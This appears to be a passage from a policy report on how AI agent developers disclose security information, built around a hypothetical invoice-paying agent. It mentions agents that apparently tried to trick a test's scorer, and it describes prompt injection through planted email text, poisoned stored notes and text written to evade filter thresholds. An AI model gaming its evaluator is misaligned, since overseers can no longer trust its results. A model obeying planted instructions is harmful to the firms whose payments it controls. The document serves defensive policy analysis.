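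CSET concludes that responsibility will shift from vendors to users, and that disclosures should therefore inform users as well as vendors. This seems right for prompt injection, since a customer can restrict the system's payments tomorrow while the vendor spends months retraining. CSET also describes attacks on machine learning as brittle, with high failure rates, and more useful as warnings than as threats. That conclusion holds up less well today, because obstacles it mentions, such as lighting and redundant sensors, make it hard to fool a car with an altered sign but don't stop a sentence planted in an email.

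### What an auditor can find from inside

An auditor with internal access can see flaws that an outsider would have to find by luck. Suppose the invoice agent skips its account check whenever a bill lists amounts in two currencies, which happens once in 50,000 bills. An outsider who sends 1,000 ordinary bills has about a 2% chance of triggering the error, while someone reading the code might notice it in an afternoon.

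The auditor can also switch off defences one at a time. In Anthropic's browser tests, a customer using the finished product could have measured only the 0.5% attack success rate. The 31.5% rate without safeguards shows how much the product depends on them, which is important to a firm that rents the same model but builds its own harness.

Internal records can show why an attack happened as well as what happened. Hugging Face could see traces of an intruder, but only investigators with access to OpenAI's records could learn that many of the agents were trying to trick the test's scorer. OpenAI needed to know this to prevent a repeat, because blocking the stolen credentials wouldn't have removed the cause of the attack.

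The most useful internal evidence of bias may be a record of what the system chose to examine. In the earlier feedback-loop example, an outsider who saw only the errors the invoice agent found might think its suspicion of foreign suppliers was justified. An auditor who also saw how many invoices it had checked from each group of suppliers could calculate that the error rates were equal.

Outside tests can still work well. Without seeing inside the shopping agents' models, researchers shuffled the products on a page and found that the agents preferred certain positions. Check Point found serious flaws in Claude Code before its source leaked. Internal access seems most valuable for finding rare errors, hidden records, and defences that mask one another's failures. None of these cases measures *d*, because none compares equally skilled teams working on the same system with and without access.

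Customers benefit from an audit only if they learn something from it. Dykstra compares the situation with the Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Such schemes give buyers structured evidence from a third party in place of an understanding they couldn't achieve alone. AI vendors don't always provide that evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HubSpot, a business software company, had a security firm test its Breeze agents but disclosed neither the method nor the results, so customers can't judge how good the test was.

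### How much developers reveal

Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the companies behind only four of the agents made substantive comments. They found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 entries on safety, testing and social impact. The share was highest, at 66%, for business workflow agents, the category that includes the invoice agent.

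| Information or arrangement | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or other programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Documented sandboxing | 9 |
| Published source code for the agent's framework or harness | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| System card for the agent, not only its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

Developers are therefore much more willing to receive reports than to publish the information that would help researchers write them. The figures cover only public information, so an agent without documented sandboxing may still be sandboxed.

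Developers can also explain an agent's safety without publishing its code. Claude Code was officially closed source, yet it was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that gives the user almost no opportunity to intervene, had no documented third-party tests or safety evaluations of its own. Researchers had already found several prompt injection flaws in it. But this doesn't show that a lack of disclosure causes flaws, since Claude Code also has reported security problems and outsiders have studied it closely.

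The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found ample information about what agents could do and much less about how developers managed their risks. The editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so we can't tell from their percentages whether the gap has grown.

Wan and colleagues cover the companies that build the models. The companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is partly due to a harder test, in which 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. The selection of companies changed too. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), also cautions about the change in criteria. But some companies did stop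 disclosing facts they had published before.

Only five of the 13 companies described their model's architecture in detail. Six (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) met none of the four indicators for basic information about the model, which also cover its size and any models it derives from. Knowing a model's size and depth seems to help attackers little, so security is a weak reason for hiding them, and competition is a more likely one.

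Eight companies described how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosing the detail their index requires causes "minimal, if any" loss of security. They point out that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, disclosed enough to meet this indicator. Wan and colleagues did not measure the effect on security, but their judgement suggests that a developer can describe its defences in useful detail without explaining how to defeat them.

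Evidence that the defences work is scarcer. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their models' mitigations worked, and none released enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A customer might know that a developer has trained its model to refuse certain requests but have no good evidence of how often the model refuses them.

Business customers may be able to get information without a law. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which have reason to ask about risks they will take on. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same group, scored 39. Direct requests have also helped. When the researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But the next year, only seven of the 23 companies they approached agreed to submit a report.

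Neither index measures how secure the products are, so neither can show whether mandatory disclosure reduces attacks. Comparisons between companies can also mislead. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored 11.2 points higher than other companies, but Wan and colleagues think the code was too new to have affected the scores. More open companies may have been more willing to sign. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Companies were also using AI much more widely, so the increase should not be blamed on falling transparency.

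### What a firm needs to secure its own installation

A firm can't protect a connection it doesn't know about. If the invoice agent sends scanned bills to another company to be read, the firm needs to know this before it can block other outgoing traffic, check the contract, or decide which bills are too sensitive to send. If the agent keeps notes from suppliers' emails, the firm needs to know where they are stored to remove a poisoned one. It also needs to know which actions the agent's bank login permits, regardless of what the agent's instructions allow.

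According to Help Net Security, buyers without such facts tend to judge a vendor by its documentation and its product's performance. They then rely more on tests during installation and on monitoring afterwards. Both are worthwhile, but a trial with fifty legitimate invoices shows little about what would happen if somebody compromised the scan-reading service.

Staufer and colleagues describe agents like HubSpot's as a joint product. Customers can't inspect the underlying model, and they may use the agent in ways the vendor can't foresee. For security, Dykstra treats an agent as a changing combination of model, tools, data, authority, context and human oversight. A description of the model alone therefore doesn't explain most of the system to the customer.

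A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components, normally with the supplier and version of each. An AI agent needs a longer list, because a model, a stored document or a skill can change its behaviour as much as a code package can. For the invoice agent, a useful list would include:

- the model's provider and exact version, and any fine-tuning
- the harness's version and the code packages it uses
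- every outside tool or skill, with the name of whoever runs it
- the origin of any training data the vendor added
- the places where the agent stores notes and documents

The firm also needs a map of data flows and permissions showing what each component can read, change or send, and which actions need approval. A list of components alone would not show that the scan reader has access to the supplier records.

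Such a list is most useful when something goes wrong with a component. When the malicious version of LiteLLM appeared, a firm with an accurate list could have searched it for the package and version instead of asking each vendor and waiting for a reply. Only the customer and its security team need the list, so it doesn't have to be public. A thief who obtained it would learn which outdated packages to attack but would still need a way to reach them.

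The list also has to stay accurate. Six of the 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' index had no published protocol for numbering and retiring model versions. An update can reverse a model's bias or change how it responds to planted text, so a firm that has tested one version needs to know when it is running another. For a tool on someone else's server, the vendor can list the name and declared version, but the customer still can't verify which code is running.

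Dykstra's conditions for what he calls accountable partial understanding would make a dry list more useful. He accepts that nobody will understand an agent completely. Instead, he wants its owners to:

- state their assumptions
- provide evidence that others can inspect
- make someone responsible
- record what remains unknown
- make the information usable by people who have to intervene
- keep it current as the system changes

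The vendor could state, for example, that nobody has tested the agent on Greek invoices. A Greek firm could then test it or keep requiring a clerk's approval. That warning would also interest fraudsters, so the vendor might send it to customers before publishing it.

Disclosure can also help defenders who aren't customers, such as a website that wants to know whether a visitor is a person or an agent, and whose agent it is. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents published stable identifying details, while six imitated ordinary browsers. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so a website can check that they are genuine. But identification could also help an attacker, who could show planted instructions to agents and an innocent page to everyone else. Identification helps honest websites control access, but agents still need protection against injection.

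### Five forms of disclosure compared

The best form of disclosure depends on who is in a position to act on the information.

| Form | Main defender it serves | What an attacker gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Outside researchers and expert customers | Everything published | Few qualified people may look, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Public summary with reviewed redactions | Customers, journalists and researchers choosing what to examine | A general picture of the safeguards | The developer may write vaguely, and the reviewer may lack expertise |
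| Confidential filing | A regulator | Nothing, unless the file leaks | Nobody may read the file, and one theft can expose many developers |
| Auditor access in a secure setting | The developer, and customers who can rely on the findings | Nothing, unless the auditor leaks information | Skilled auditors are scarce, and their findings go out of date |
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | The developer first, then customers | Details of the flaw after the delay, and perhaps clues from the repair | It assumes that a repair or a good workaround exists |

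Full publication brings in people the developer would not have thought to hire. It works best for parts that remain safe when attackers understand them, and for products that enough people care about. However, a developer can publish a product without explaining it. DeepSeek and Meta published the weights of their main models but scored poorly on Wan and colleagues' index, so a customer could download a model and still know little about its data or risks.

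A public summary can help customers choose a product and tell researchers what to test. The laws in California and New York let developers make their own redactions without an official approving them first. A reviewer who saw the unredacted version could reject a redaction that cites cybersecurity to hide an embarrassing test result. Reviewing every update to an agent would be slow, so it may make sense to review the first version and then a sample of later changes.

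Scattering design details across many documents is not a reliable way to hide them. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for public information about six companies. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found useful information that their own team had missed, though on eight it missed information that the team had found. People still had to check the results, but an attacker could use a similar tool to piece together a system's design from manuals, job advertisements and conference talks.

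A confidential filing can contain much more detail. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed suitable safety tests before they allow its deployment, and a regulator can't judge that from a polished public summary. But a regulator improves security only if its staff read the filing, understand it and have the power to demand changes. If nobody examines the filing, *d* stays at 1 and attackers have one more copy to steal.

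The risk of theft from a regulator is easy to underestimate because one theft can expose many vendors at once. Suppose 50 vendors each have a 2% chance per year of having their design documents stolen, and all of them file copies with a regulator whose archive has a 1% chance of being stolen each year. Each vendor's annual risk rises only to about 3%, but a theft from the regulator would expose all 50 sets, and thieves could search them for weaknesses that the products share.

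The best protection is to keep the secrets most useful to attackers out of the archive. The file should describe how the invoice agent stores its bank password but never include the password itself, and it doesn't need each customer's payment limits. The EU avoids creating one large archive by making providers keep the documents until an authority asks for them, but officials may not ask until after an attack.

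An auditor in a secure setting could study the weights, code and logs on the developer's own machines and take away only the conclusions. A skilled auditor could learn more this way than from a filing, and there would be fewer copies to steal. The auditor's dependence on the developer is a bigger problem. If the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can withhold the report, an auditor who wants more work has a reason to soften the findings. A regulator could appoint the auditor and require the developer to publish the audit's scope, the version tested, the main findings and which of them remain unresolved.

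The audit will also become outdated quickly, because an agent that gets a new tool isn't quite the system that the auditor approved. The vendor could have the auditor repeat a small set of tests after each important change and save the full review for a new model or payment system.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, unlike the other forms, concerns a known flaw. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* explains that publishing the flaw after a delay informs everyone affected and teaches other developers to avoid the mistake. Even if nobody discloses the flaw, an attacker may discover it independently.

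The usual process, in which the vendor fixes a flaw before the researcher publishes it, needs little change for an error in the harness. If splitting a large bill gets past the approval limit, the vendor can write a rule that adds up related bills and update its customers' software before publication. Flaws in the model itself are harder to handle this way. If a certain kind of sentence hijacks the model in 30% of attempts, retraining might reduce that to 10%, but nobody can say when the flaw is fixed, so waiting for a complete repair could keep customers uninformed forever.

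CSET's advice suggests a better sequence for such cases. The researcher tells the vendor, the vendor warns customers and gives them a way to limit the harm, and the public announcement follows once customers have had time to act, even if the model still has the flaw. For the invoice agent, the vendor might tell customers to require a clerk's approval for every new account until further notice.

CSET also wants researchers to provide working examples of attacks, because a customer with an adapted model may have no other way to tell whether the model is vulnerable. But a fraudster could use the same examples as ready-made attacks. The vendor could offer a test that runs inside the customer's installation with payments disabled, and publish only a general description of the attack. That would keep the details fairly secure among 20 customers, but a test sent to 20,000 will probably leak.

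### Choosing a form for each layer

Each layer of the invoice agent has different secrets and a different owner, so one disclosure rule for the whole agent would reveal too much about some layers and too little about others.

| Layer | To the public | To customers | To an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, known limits, summary of test results | Exact version and notice of changes | Weights or unrestricted testing, with safeguards on and off |
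| Harness | Code for fixed checks, general description of other safeguards | Permissions, default settings, component list | All code, standing instructions and filter thresholds |
| Tools and data | Types of data the agent uses | Every outside service and data flow | Samples of records, including which bills the agent checked |
| Deployment | How to report a flaw | Recommended setup and incident notices | Servers, access rights, logs and monitoring rules |

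Giving auditors access seems the best main way to disclose the model. Publishing the weights would help outside researchers, but it would also let attackers practise attacks in private, and the developer could never undo the release. The invoice agent's vendor rents its model, so the vendor may be unable to give an auditor this access. The model's developer would have to arrange the audit and share the results with companies that build on the model.

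The case for publication is strongest for the harness. A fraudster who reads the code that compares account numbers still can't make it accept a different number, while an outside reader may find a case it misses. The vendor should show the filter's exact thresholds only to an auditor, because a fraudster who knew them could write text that evades them. Customers need to know all the permissions whether or not the code is public.

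For tools and data, the component list and data map provide most of the benefit, and customers are the people who can use them. An auditor should be able to examine sample records to find biased checks, but publishing those records would expose suppliers' prices and bank details. If the auditor finds that foreign suppliers face unfair delays, the vendor can tell those suppliers without revealing the scoring formula.

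In the deployment layer, the firm itself holds many of the important facts, such as which staff can change supplier records and which alerts would wake someone at night. A fraudster could use these details directly, while few outside researchers could do anything with them, so the firm should show them only to an auditor it trusts. Coordinated disclosure is still useful here, because a stranger who notices that the firm has left the agent's logs open on the internet needs an address to write to and a reason to believe that the firm will welcome the report and not sue.
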